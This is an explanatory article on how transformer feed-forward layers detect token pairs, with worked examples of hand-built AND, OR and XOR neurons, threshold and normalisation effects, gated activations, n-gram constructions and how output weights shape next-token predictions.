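# How feed-forward layers in transformers detect and store token pairs

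## What a feed-forward layer computes, and how two tokens reach it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Most current models use the transformer design, which alternates attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

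One of the simplest things a feed-forward layer can do is respond to two particular words together. "Hot" followed by "dog" calls for a different continuation than either word alone. Such pairs interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, because the case is small enough to work out in full. Feed-forward layers also seem to respond to word combinations in practice. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting individual feed-forward units, except for those about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

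### From text to logits

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (around 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). It then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for every position in the text. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, then, the stream is the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one block of the network as two updates:

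x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

In a transformer block, attention runs before the feed-forward layer and adds information from other tokens to the vector at each position. This lets the feed-forward layer detect pairs of tokens, even though it processes each position separately.

Real models also normalise the vector before each update. For example, the small models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) divide it by its root-mean-square size and then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Hand calculations usually leave this step out, because everything except a scaling that varies with the input can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

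After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is its score for coming next. The model turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the original feed-forward layer in matrix form: multiply the input by one matrix, add a bias, set negative numbers to zero, multiply by a second matrix, add another bias. The same calculation is easier to think about one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time. Leaving aside the last bias, which is a constant, it is

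output = Σᵢ f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream at one position, and the vector wᵢ holds neuron i's input weights. The dot product wᵢ · x multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product is large when x points strongly along wᵢ. Adding the bias bᵢ, a single number, gives the pre-activation. The activation function f turns that into the neuron's activation, also a single number. The neuron then contributes its activation times its output weights vᵢ, a vector with as many entries as x. Zhang and colleagues call wᵢ the neuron's key and vᵢ its value, following a common view of the layer as a memory.

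A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. For example, Shazeer's baseline model has 3,072 neurons for a stream of 768 entries.

The layer can respond specifically to a pair of tokens only because f is nonlinear. If f passed every number through unchanged, the two matrices would reduce to one, and the layer's response to two pieces of information would be the sum of its responses to each, with nothing specific to the combination.

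The original choice of f was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoothed version, GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. GELU is close to ReLU far from zero, but it has a smooth curve where ReLU has a corner, and it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 near z = −0.75. SiLU, also known as Swish, replaces Φ(z) with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and dips further.

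| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) treats ReLU, GELU and SiLU as one family. Each multiplies its input by the probability that the input clears a threshold, which is fixed at zero for ReLU and random for the other two. Someone setting weights by hand can silence a neuron completely with ReLU, because it outputs exactly zero for every negative pre-activation, whereas GELU and SiLU output small negative values.

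### Gated layers

Most of the best-known current models use neither of the plain forms. They have gated layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results:

output = Σᵢ f(gᵢ · x) (wᵢ · x) vᵢ

With SiLU as f this is SwiGLU, and with GELU it is GEGLU. A gated layer needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep both versions at about 4.7 million weights per layer. He trained each variant to fill in missing text. The ReLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.677, compared with 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. A version with the multiplication but no activation function reached 1.648, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer trained only one full-length model per variant, but repeated shorter runs differed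 from one another by much less than this gain. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for the gain as poorly understood.

SwiGLU still spread to PaLM, LLaMA, Qwen and other models, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that SiLU is the only component common to all five. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) instead uses squared ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and squares positive ones.

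Solar Open and Nemotron 3 Nano replace the single wide layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward layers from which a router picks a few for each token (8 out of 128 in Solar Open). Each expert's output is still a sum over its neurons.

A ReLU neuron either adds its output weights vᵢ to the residual stream or does nothing. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can also subtract them, which happens when gᵢ · x is strongly positive and wᵢ · x is strongly negative. Flipping the signs of both wᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the sign of the activation means little without the sign of the output weights.

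Many current layers, gated or not, also have no bias. But Elhage and colleagues note that a model can keep one entry of the stream always equal to one, so that a neuron's weight on that entry works as its bias.

### How the previous token arrives

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. At "dog", its only input is the stream at "dog". A neuron there can respond to "hot dog" only if attention has already copied information that identifies "hot" into that stream.

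An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. To update a position, each head multiplies the stream at that position and at each earlier one by a value matrix, then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights that add up to one. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. The head computes the weights by comparing the receiving position with each candidate, and the comparison can depend on distance as well as content. A head can therefore learn to put nearly all its weight on the previous position, whatever token is there. Researchers call this a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues found one in the first layer of a small two-layer, attention-only model. It attended mainly to the previous token, and somewhat to the current token and the token two positions back.

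Take the cleanest case: the first block of a model, with a single head that puts all its weight one step back. Write e(A) for the embedding of token A, and M for the head's value and output matrices multiplied together. When the text contains "A B", the stream at B after attention is

x = e(B) + M e(A)

and a neuron with input weights w and bias b has the pre-activation

w · x + b = w · e(B) + w · M e(A) + b

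The neuron adds a number that depends only on the current token, a number that depends only on the previous token, and a constant. Elhage and colleagues derive the general form for a one-layer transformer, ignoring normalisation and biases. For each neuron, every token has one weight for being the current token and another for each head that might bring it in from another position. The two tokens need not be adjacent, since a head that attends to the most recent verb would deliver that verb in the same way.

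In a trained model, the input to a feed-forward layer is only roughly the sum of two vectors. Attention heads spread their weight over several positions, multiple heads write to the same residual stream, and from the second block on, the stream also carries the output of earlier feed-forward layers. The approximation is therefore best near the start of the network.

The matrix M matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the head copied the previous token's embedding unchanged. The stream after "house dog" would then be e(dog) + e(house), and after "dog house" it would be e(house) + e(dog), which is the same vector. No neuron could tell them apart, however one chose its weights. In general the two orders differ by

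(M − I)(e(A) − e(B))

where I is the matrix that leaves vectors alone, and this is zero when M = I. Merely shrinking the copy, say by half, breaks the tie but not very usefully. A neuron's weight for "A was the previous token" would always be half its weight for "A is the current token", so it could not respond to A in the earlier place without responding twice as much to A in the later one. If M turns the embedding into a direction of its own, the two weights are free to differ. There is usually room for this. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models token embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, and they believe that the stream often sets aside part of the rest for tokens other than the current one.

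For example, a toy stream could have four entries that stand for "current token is A", "current token is B", "previous token was A" and "previous token was B". Then "A B" gives (0, 1, 1, 0) and "B A" gives (1, 0, 0, 1). A neuron with input weights (0, 1, 1, 0) and no bias has a pre-activation of 2 for "A B" and 0 for "B A", so it distinguishes the two orders. But it also has a pre-activation of 1 when A comes before an unrelated token or an unrelated token comes before B. ReLU passes these half-matches through, so the neuron needs a bias to remove them.

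A gated neuron can avoid the half-matches without a bias if its gate weights pick out only "previous token was A" and its linear weights pick out only "current token is B". The product for "A B" is SiLU(1) × 1, or about 0.73, and it is zero if either token is missing. Real embeddings overlap, so the zeros become small numbers. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models and found many neurons whose two weight vectors were nearly at right angles but seemed to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. A trained neuron with two very different sets of input weights therefore may not be detecting two different things.

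### Two meanings of "bigram"

A bigram is a sequence of two tokens, and the word gets used for two different jobs that a model does.

Bigram prediction means guessing the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Only the first token of the pair is an input. This prediction needs no attention or neurons. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which only multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. At best, this model matches the statistics of which token follows which. Every larger transformer also has this direct path, which tends to supply the bigrams that general grammatical rules do not cover, such as "Barack Obama".

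Token-pair detection means recognising that two input tokens have occurred together, usually to predict a third. Adding up evidence from each token separately will not do this in general. Suppose "A B" and "C D" should both lead to label 1, while "A D" and "C B" should lead to label 2. In a purely additive model, label 1's lead over label 2 is the sum of one number for the first token and one for the second. The leads for "A B" and "C D" therefore have the same total as the leads for "A D" and "C B", because the same four numbers go into both. But the first total has to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of numbers works.

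Attention can do slightly more than plain addition, because how strongly a head attends can depend on both tokens. This was not enough to prevent errors in the one-layer attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues. The attended token alone determines which logits a head raises or lowers, and the attention strength only scales the change. If one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind. A neuron that is active for "keep in" and inactive for "keep at" can raise "mind" without changing the logit for "bay".

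## Building a neuron that fires on one token pair

With a suitable negative bias, a ReLU neuron ignores half-matches and responds only to the full pair. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives a compact example in a study of how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays:

ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

Here is_michael is 1 if the previous token is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and is_jordan is 1 if the current token is "Jordan" and 0 otherwise. The neuron is an AND gate that outputs 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

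### Choosing the weights and the threshold

We can build this neuron from two vectors in the residual stream: j, the embedding of "Jordan", and m, the vector that attention adds when the previous token is "Michael". We assume that both have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to the vectors of all other tokens. The input weights w = m + j then put a weight of 1 on each condition, so the dot product w · x is 2 for "Michael Jordan", 1 if only one of the tokens is in place, and 0 if neither is.

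The last step is to set the bias to −t, which gives the neuron a threshold of t. The neuron then fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, only when w · x is greater than t.

| Text | w · x | Pre-activation, bias −1 | ReLU | Pre-activation, bias −1.5 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
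| Keith Smith | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

Half-matches reach 1 and the full pair reaches 2, so the neuron fires only on the pair if the threshold is at least 1 and less than 2.

Some of these values tolerate error better than others. At a threshold of 1, a half-match brings the input exactly to the threshold, so the slightest positive error makes the neuron fire. A threshold of 1.5 puts a half-match 0.5 below the threshold and a full match 0.5 above it. This weakens the activation from 1 to 0.5, but doubling the output weights makes up for that.

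The two weights need not be equal. If the conditions contribute a and b, with a the larger, the threshold must lie between a and a + b, so the usable range has width b. If attention delivers "Michael" at half strength, the pair reaches 1.5 while "Jordan" alone still reaches 1, which halves the range. Doubling the weights on m restores the range but also doubles any noise in that direction.

### Lookalikes and noise

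Trained embeddings are not all at right angles to each other, and similar tokens often have similar vectors. Say the vector for "Michel" as the previous token also has length 1, and its dot product with m is 0.7. "Michel Jordan" then reaches 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron fires with an activation of 0.2, which is 40% of its response to the true pair.

Raising the threshold to 1.7 stops the neuron from firing on "Michel Jordan", but that pair is again right at the threshold, and "Michael Jordan" is only 0.3 above it. A threshold of 1.85, halfway between the two, leaves a margin of 0.15 on each side. In general, a lookalike with overlap s shrinks the usable range from 1 to 1 − s, regardless of the threshold.

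Changing the direction of the input weights can do better. Write m′ for the "Michel" vector and replace m in the weights by

(m − 0.7 m′) / 0.51

This new vector has a dot product of exactly 1 with m and exactly 0 with m′. "Michel Jordan" is now an ordinary half-match, which falls the full 0.5 below a threshold of 1.5. But the new vector is longer than m, with a length of 1.4, so it picks up 1.4 times as much random noise from the rest of the stream. The more m′ overlaps with m, the longer the new vector has to be and the more noise it picks up. At an overlap of 0.9, its length would be 2.3.

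The neuron can tolerate some error in how its two conditions are represented. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a yes-or-no feature as linearly represented with interference ε if some weighted sum of the network's activations, plus a constant, is always within ε of the right answer, 0 or 1. If both of the neuron's conditions meet this standard, their sum is off by less than 2ε. A threshold of 1.5 can tolerate errors up to 0.5, so it works whenever ε is at most 0.25.

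It would not be enough to require only that some boundary separate the cases where a feature is present from those where it is absent. Hänni and colleagues point out that the gap at such a boundary can be arbitrarily small. They prove that two features can each meet this weaker standard even though no feed-forward layer can make their AND meet it.

### How normalisation moves the threshold

The numbers so far leave out normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters the feed-forward layer. If the stream contains only the two token vectors, at right angles and each of length 1, their sum has length √2, or about 1.414. Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks each vector's contribution to 1/√2, or about 0.707.

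"Michael Jordan" now reaches 1.414 instead of 2, and a half-match reaches 0.707 instead of 1. Usable thresholds therefore lie between 0.707 and 1.414, with a midpoint of about 1.06. With the old threshold of 1.5, the neuron would never fire.

Many models divide the stream by the root-mean-square size of its entries, which gives a vector with d entries a length of √d. With 768 entries, every number in the previous paragraph grows by a factor of about 28. This factor is the same for every input, so dividing the input weights by it cancels the growth.

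A factor that changes with the text is more of a problem. Suppose that other attention heads add a vector of length k, at right angles to both tokens. The pair then reaches

2 / √(2 + k²)

For k = 2 this is 0.82, still above the 0.707 that a half-match reaches when the stream contains nothing else. For k = 3 it is 0.60, so any fixed threshold low enough for the neuron to fire on the pair also makes it fire on a half-match when the stream contains nothing else. The two values are equal at k = √6, or about 2.4.

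### Replacing the bias

Neurons in layers without biases need a constant from somewhere else.

One source is the always-1 entry of the stream that Elhage and colleagues describe. An input weight of −1.5 on that entry copes better with normalisation than a real bias of −1.5 does. If the model writes the constant into the stream before normalisation, then normalisation divides it by the same number r as everything else, and the pre-activation is

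(is_michael + is_jordan − 1.5) / r

Whether this is positive does not depend on r, so the neuron fires on the right pair in every context, although the strength of its response varies with the context.

The tokens can also supply the constant. Every position has exactly one current token, so subtracting 1.5 from the weight on every current token has the same effect as a bias of −1.5. "Jordan" gets a weight of −0.5, every other current token gets −1.5, and "Michael" as the previous token keeps its weight of 1. The sum is 0.5 for "Michael Jordan", −0.5 for "Michael Smith" and "Keith Jordan", and −1.5 for "Keith Smith", as in the table above. With dense embeddings, the weights can do this only if the embeddings share a component. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small trained network with a similar solution. It had no bias but, given enough input features, simulated one by averaging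 over many of them.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A gated neuron needs no constant, because it multiplies its two readings instead of adding them. Gerstner and Schütze explain this geometrically. If the gate weights and the linear weights point in the same direction, the neuron activates positively on half of the input space. If they are at right angles, it activates strongly positively only in the quarter where both readings are positive.

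The gated neuron's output falls more gradually than the ReLU neuron's as its inputs weaken, which makes it worse at rejecting partial matches but more robust to rescaling. With "previous token is Michael" on the gate and "current token is Jordan" on the linear weights, the neuron outputs 0.73 for the true pair and 0.47 for "Michel Jordan". That is 64% as much, compared with 40% for the ReLU neuron at a threshold of 1.5, because the gated neuron has no threshold to cut off a partial match. Rescaling both readings to 0.707 lowers the gated neuron's response to the true pair from 0.73 to 0.33 but cannot switch it off.

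Two negative readings also cause a problem, because they produce a positive output. If both readings are −1, the neuron outputs SiLU(−1) × (−1) = 0.27, even though neither token is present. Using ReLU instead of SiLU in the gate would prevent this, since ReLU outputs zero for every negative reading.

Trained models seem to use the double negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that sorts a gated neuron's activations by the signs of its two readings. They ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens and examined a neuron in the last layer whose output weights promote "again". Both sets of input weights point away from "again". Both readings were negative only 17% of the time, but the largest activations of this kind often came where "again" was a plausible next token, such as after "once". The strongest activations with two positive readings had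 no obvious pattern. Someone looking only at the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed what it does for "again".

### ORs, vetoes and clean-up

Lowering the threshold of the ReLU neuron to anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1 turns it into a detector for either token. Its output is not the same in every case, however. With a threshold of 0 it is 1 for one token and 2 for both. A true OR takes one more step:

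1 − ReLU(1 − is_michael − is_jordan)

The neuron in this formula is active only when both tokens are missing. A negative output weight subtracts its activation from a constant 1.

A plain sum is enough to handle alternatives in the same position. The previous token cannot be both "Michael" and "Mike", so each can have a weight of 1. With a weight of 1 on "Jordan" and a threshold of 1.5, the neuron fires only on "Michael Jordan" and "Mike Jordan".

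A negative input weight can keep the neuron from firing even when both tokens are present. Suppose the stream also has a feature for text about statistics, where "Michael Jordan" is more likely to mean the statistician than the basketball player. A weight of −1 on that feature lowers the sum for the name from 2 to 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5. Any weight of −0.5 or lower is enough.

The OR formula is also useful for cleaning up noisy values. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses two ReLU steps for this:

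y = ReLU(x − 1/4)

result = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y)

The clean-up formulas turn inputs up to 1/4 into 0 and inputs from 3/4 upwards into 1. They don't fully round values in between, although the clean-up is presented in the paper as rounding everything below 1/2 to 0 and everything else to 1. For example, an input of 0.4 becomes 0.3. The clean-up therefore tolerates errors of up to 0.25, the same as the AND neuron with a threshold of 1.5, and it needs two additional layers.

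### Non-linear excess

For a neuron with less tidy inputs or a smooth activation function, it helps to have a number for how AND-like its response is. Write f for the neuron's activation. The non-linear excess is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

If the neuron just adds up its evidence for the two tokens, the excess is zero. For a perfect AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for a perfect OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The last term, the activation for "neither", is a baseline. Google DeepMind's team notes that a neuron's average activation is generally far from zero, so one should subtract this baseline from each of the other three terms, which gives the expression above. In a trained model, each term is an average over many names, such as all the athletes called Michael who are not Michael Jordan.

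Here are the values for neurons with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, along with the gated neuron, which has no bias.

| Neuron | Both | One only | Neither | Non-linear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 0 | −0.159 | 0.68 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0 | −0.269 | 0.46 |
| SwiGLU, no bias | 0.731 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

Google DeepMind's team describes GELU as a "soft ReLU" that can implement an AND gate reasonably well. How well it does this depends on the size of the weights. With a bias of −1.5, the GELU neuron outputs 0.35 for the pair and −0.15 for a half-match, so a half-match subtracts almost half as much as the pair adds. Tripling the weights and the bias changes the outputs to 1.40 and −0.10, because larger pre-activations make the smooth curve look more like ReLU's sharp corner.

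A neuron can have a positive excess without being a pair detector. For the ReLU neuron with weights of 1, the excess equals the threshold t when t is between 0 and 1, and 2 − t when t is between 1 and 2. The excess is therefore 0.5 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 1.5. Half-matches don't activate the neuron at 1.5, but at 0.5 they activate it a third as strongly as the pair does. Identifying a pair detector therefore requires checking the four activations separately as well as the excess, including in a trained model.

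### Two pairs that one neuron cannot separate

Tim Duncan also played basketball, so the model would need one neuron instead of two if the same neuron could fire on both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" and promote "basketball". An ordinary neuron cannot do this without also firing on "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan".

The reason is the one that limits purely additive models. Write z for the pre-activation, which is one number for the previous token plus one for the current token plus the bias. The two right names and the two crossed ones then have the same total:

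z(Michael, Jordan) + z(Tim, Duncan) = z(Michael, Duncan) + z(Tim, Jordan)

If the neuron fires on both real names, the left side is positive. The right side is then positive too, so at least one of its two terms must be positive. This means the neuron also fires on "Michael Duncan", "Tim Jordan", or both.

A higher threshold does not help. The larger of the two crossed pre-activations is at least as large as the average of the two right ones, which is at least as large as the smaller right one. So with any weights, some wrong name activates the neuron at least as strongly as one of the right names does. This holds for GELU and SiLU as well as ReLU, because all three increase steadily once the pre-activation is above zero.

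The argument does assume that the two tokens contribute separately. Normalisation can break this assumption if the four combinations have different lengths, although this is hardly something to rely on when setting weights by hand. Gated neurons are a more important exception. Let the gate read "Michael" minus "Tim", and let the linear weights read "Jordan" minus "Duncan":

| Text | Gate | Linear | Product | SwiGLU |
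|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Tim Jordan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.27 |

The activation is positive for both real names and negative for both crossed ones. This works because of the double negative, which was a problem in a detector for a single pair. However, the response to "Tim Duncan" is much weaker than the response to the other real name, and the neuron suppresses "basketball" for the crossed names.

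The simple remedy with ordinary neurons is to use two, one for each name, with the same output weights. The limit applies only to individual neurons, so the layer as a whole can distinguish all four combinations.

### One neuron for every possible pair

The most thorough version of this remedy is in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024). An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, using a fixed table of probabilities. The paper proves that for every such model, some transformer assigns exactly the same probability to every text. Its most direct construction has one layer and n − 1 attention heads. For n = 3, where the next token depends on a token pair, the construction works as follows.

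1. Each of the two heads attends to exactly one position, and between them they cover the last two tokens. Every position t has a label of length 1 with the entries √(1/t) and √(1 − 1/t), and each head compares the current label with earlier labels, shifted by a fixed distance. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is greatest when they are identical, so only one position gives the best match. The proof uses hard attention, which puts all the weight there.
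2. Each head outputs a one-hot vector, a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary that is 1 for the token it found and 0 for all others. Placed end to end, the two lists contain exactly two 1s.
3. A feed-forward layer has one neuron for every possible pair. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on its two tokens and a bias of −1, so it is the same AND gate as the "Michael Jordan" neuron. Exactly one neuron in the layer is active, with an activation of 1.
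4. The active neuron's output weights are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities for its pair. Turning logits into probabilities undoes the logarithm and gives back the original table.

For longer histories, a neuron that checks m conditions gets a bias of −(m − 1). The sum is m if all the conditions hold and at most m − 1 otherwise, so the usable range for the threshold still has a width of 1. But the errors of the m inputs can add up, so with the threshold in the middle of the range, each input has to be within 1/(2m) of its true value, which is 0.25 for a pair and 0.1 for five tokens.

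This construction is exact, but every ordered pair of tokens needs its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 2.5 billion neurons, whereas a layer of Shazeer's baseline model has 3,072. Hänni and colleagues call using one neuron per pair the naive solution and show how pairs can share neurons.

Svete and Cotterell do not claim that trained models work this way. Their proof leaves out layer normalisation, and they point out that real models use neither hard attention nor such sparse vectors. They also prove the same result for a single head with n − 1 layers, and for a single head and a single layer followed by a deeper feed-forward network. Because these different designs can compute the same function, they conclude that individual components, such as where each head attends, provide no canonical way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model.

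## Choosing output weights so that detected pairs become predictions and later features

An active neuron adds its output weights v, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If later layers leave that addition alone, its effect on the logit of any token is

change in logit = activation × (v · u)

where u is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. These dot products determine which tokens gain or lose when the neuron fires.

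### From activation to odds

With a threshold of 1.5, the "Michael Jordan" neuron has an activation of 0.5 on the full name. Suppose its output weights have a dot product of 8 with the unembedding vector of "basketball" and 0 with every other token's. The neuron then adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the logit of "basketball". Since the model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, this multiplies the odds of "basketball" by e⁴, or about 55. A probability of 1% becomes 36%, and 10% becomes 86%.

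Reversing the same calculation gives the weight. Raising a probability from 1% to 90% multiplies the odds by 891, which adds ln 891 ≈ 6.8 to the log-odds. With an activation of 0.5, the dot product must be 6.8 / 0.5 = 13.6.

Larger output weights also magnify the neuron's errors. "Michel Jordan" gave an activation of 0.2. With a dot product of 8, that adds 1.6 to the logit of "basketball" and multiplies its odds by 5. If the neuron uses GELU instead of ReLU, a half-match such as "Keith Jordan" gives an activation of −0.15, which reduces the odds of "basketball" to 29% of what they were.

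Real unembedding vectors overlap, so raising one token's logit also raises those of related tokens. For example, "basketball" and "football" might have unembedding vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5. If the output weights are 8 times the "basketball" vector, an activation of 0.5 raises the "basketball" logit by 4 and the "football" logit by 2. The probability of "basketball" then grows by a factor of only e², about 7, relative to that of "football". As with lookalike inputs, the fix is to subtract half of the "football" vector from the "basketball" vector and rescale. The final normalisation also changes the neuron's effect on the logits, so if it halves the residual stream, the neuron raises the "basketball" logit by 2 instead of 4.

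A neuron can also write a whole distribution over next tokens. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* did this with one neuron per pair, using log-probabilities as the output weights. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes the single-token version, a matrix that turns the current token's embedding into the log-probabilities of the next token. The matrix works because the embeddings are nearly orthogonal. If other parts of the model already contribute to the logits, then to avoid counting the same evidence twice, the neuron's output weights should be the difference between the desired and existing logits, divided by the neuron's activation.

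Several neurons may be active on the same pair, and then their output weights have to be chosen jointly. Let k be the list of all activations in the layer, W the matrix of output weights, and t the vector that the layer should add. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

W′ = W + (t − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

If only one neuron is active, at 0.5, the rule changes that neuron's output weights by twice the missing vector and leaves the other neurons' weights unchanged. ROME, a method for editing facts in trained models, uses a refined form that changes the layer's output for common activation patterns as little as possible. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built around this and similar methods. The researchers used it to edit layer 17 of GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, so that "Elon Musk was born in" led to "Germany". To track the prediction, they multiplied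 the stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix. In the unedited model, "South", for South Africa, became the top prediction only at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" became the top prediction at layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that output weights solved for a target answer can produce it through a different process from the one the model learned.

### Combining detectors

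The layer needs two AND neurons with the same output weights to raise "basketball" for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" but not for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". In this example, those weights have a dot product of 8 with the vector for "basketball".

| Text | "Michael Jordan" neuron | "Tim Duncan" neuron | Change in "basketball" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0.5 | 0 | +4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0.5 | +4 |
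| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each crossed name contains only one token from each neuron's pair, so it falls below both thresholds. The layer computes an OR of two ANDs, with addition in the residual stream acting as the OR.

At most one of these two neurons can fire at a time, but other detectors can fire together. If one neuron responds to the player's name and another to an earlier mention of the Chicago Bulls, the logit for "basketball" rises by 8, which multiplies its odds by nearly 3,000. Adding their contributions is reasonable if the two pieces of evidence are independent. To implement a strict OR, a later layer has to cap the sum.

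Subtraction gives an exclusive OR (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. "Not good" and "very bad" are negative, while "very good" and "not bad" are not. Let a be 1 if the previous token is "not", and let b be 1 if the current token is "bad" rather than "good". Then the phrase is negative when

a + b − 2 · AND(a, b)

equals 1. With both conditions present the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The stream already carries a and b, so later parts of the model can use the first two terms directly and only the AND needs a neuron. At a threshold of 1.5 that neuron's activation is 0.5, so its output weight has to be −4 instead of −2.

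One neuron plus the direct path can therefore solve the task that no additive model can, in which "A B" and "C D" lead to one label and "A D" and "C B" lead to another. But it would fail on the basketball players. If a stands for "Tim" and b for "Duncan", then "Keith Smith" gives 0, just as "Michael Jordan" does, so the model would predict "basketball" for both.

### Detecting three tokens in two steps

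A pair detector can also write something for a later layer to use. Take the phrase "New York Times":

1. In the first block, at "York", attention brings in "New", and a neuron with a threshold of 1.5 fires with an activation of 0.5. Its output weights are 2q, where q is an unused direction of length 1, so the stream at "York" gains exactly q.
2. In the second block, at "Times", a previous-token head copies the stream from "York". The head's matrix turns q into a different direction, q′, which now means that the two tokens before this one were "New York".
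3. A neuron in the second block's feed-forward layer has a weight of 1 on q′, a weight of 1 on "current token is Times" and a threshold of 1.5. It fires only on the full phrase and raises "reporter".

A single neuron could check all three tokens at once with a threshold of 2.5, if there were enough attention heads to bring them in. The two-step version is better at rejecting some errors. Suppose "New" is replaced by a token that has an overlap of 0.7 with it. The single neuron reaches 2.7 and fires at 0.2, which is 40% of its full response. In the two-step version, the first neuron also fires at 0.2, but it adds only 0.4q, so the second neuron reaches 1.4 and does not fire. The second neuron would still fire if a similar token replaced "Times", because that token passes through only one threshold.

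The two-step version can also reuse the "New York" feature for "New York City" and "New York Yankees", but it needs an extra block and a direction in the residual stream that nothing else interferes with.

### What the output weights show

Researchers can try to infer the purpose of a neuron in a trained model from its output weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the standard method, vocabulary projection, which multiplies the weights by the unembedding matrix and sorts the tokens by score. The neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens most and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones. How informative this method is depends on what the neuron does.

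| What the output weights do | Example | What the projection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a next token | 8 toward "basketball" | "basketball" and its relatives at the top |
| Write a feature for later layers | 2q for "New York" | Scores near zero and no clear pattern |
| Remove the triggering token | −2 times the embedding of "Jordan" | "Jordan" at the bottom, if the model uses one table for embedding and unembedding |

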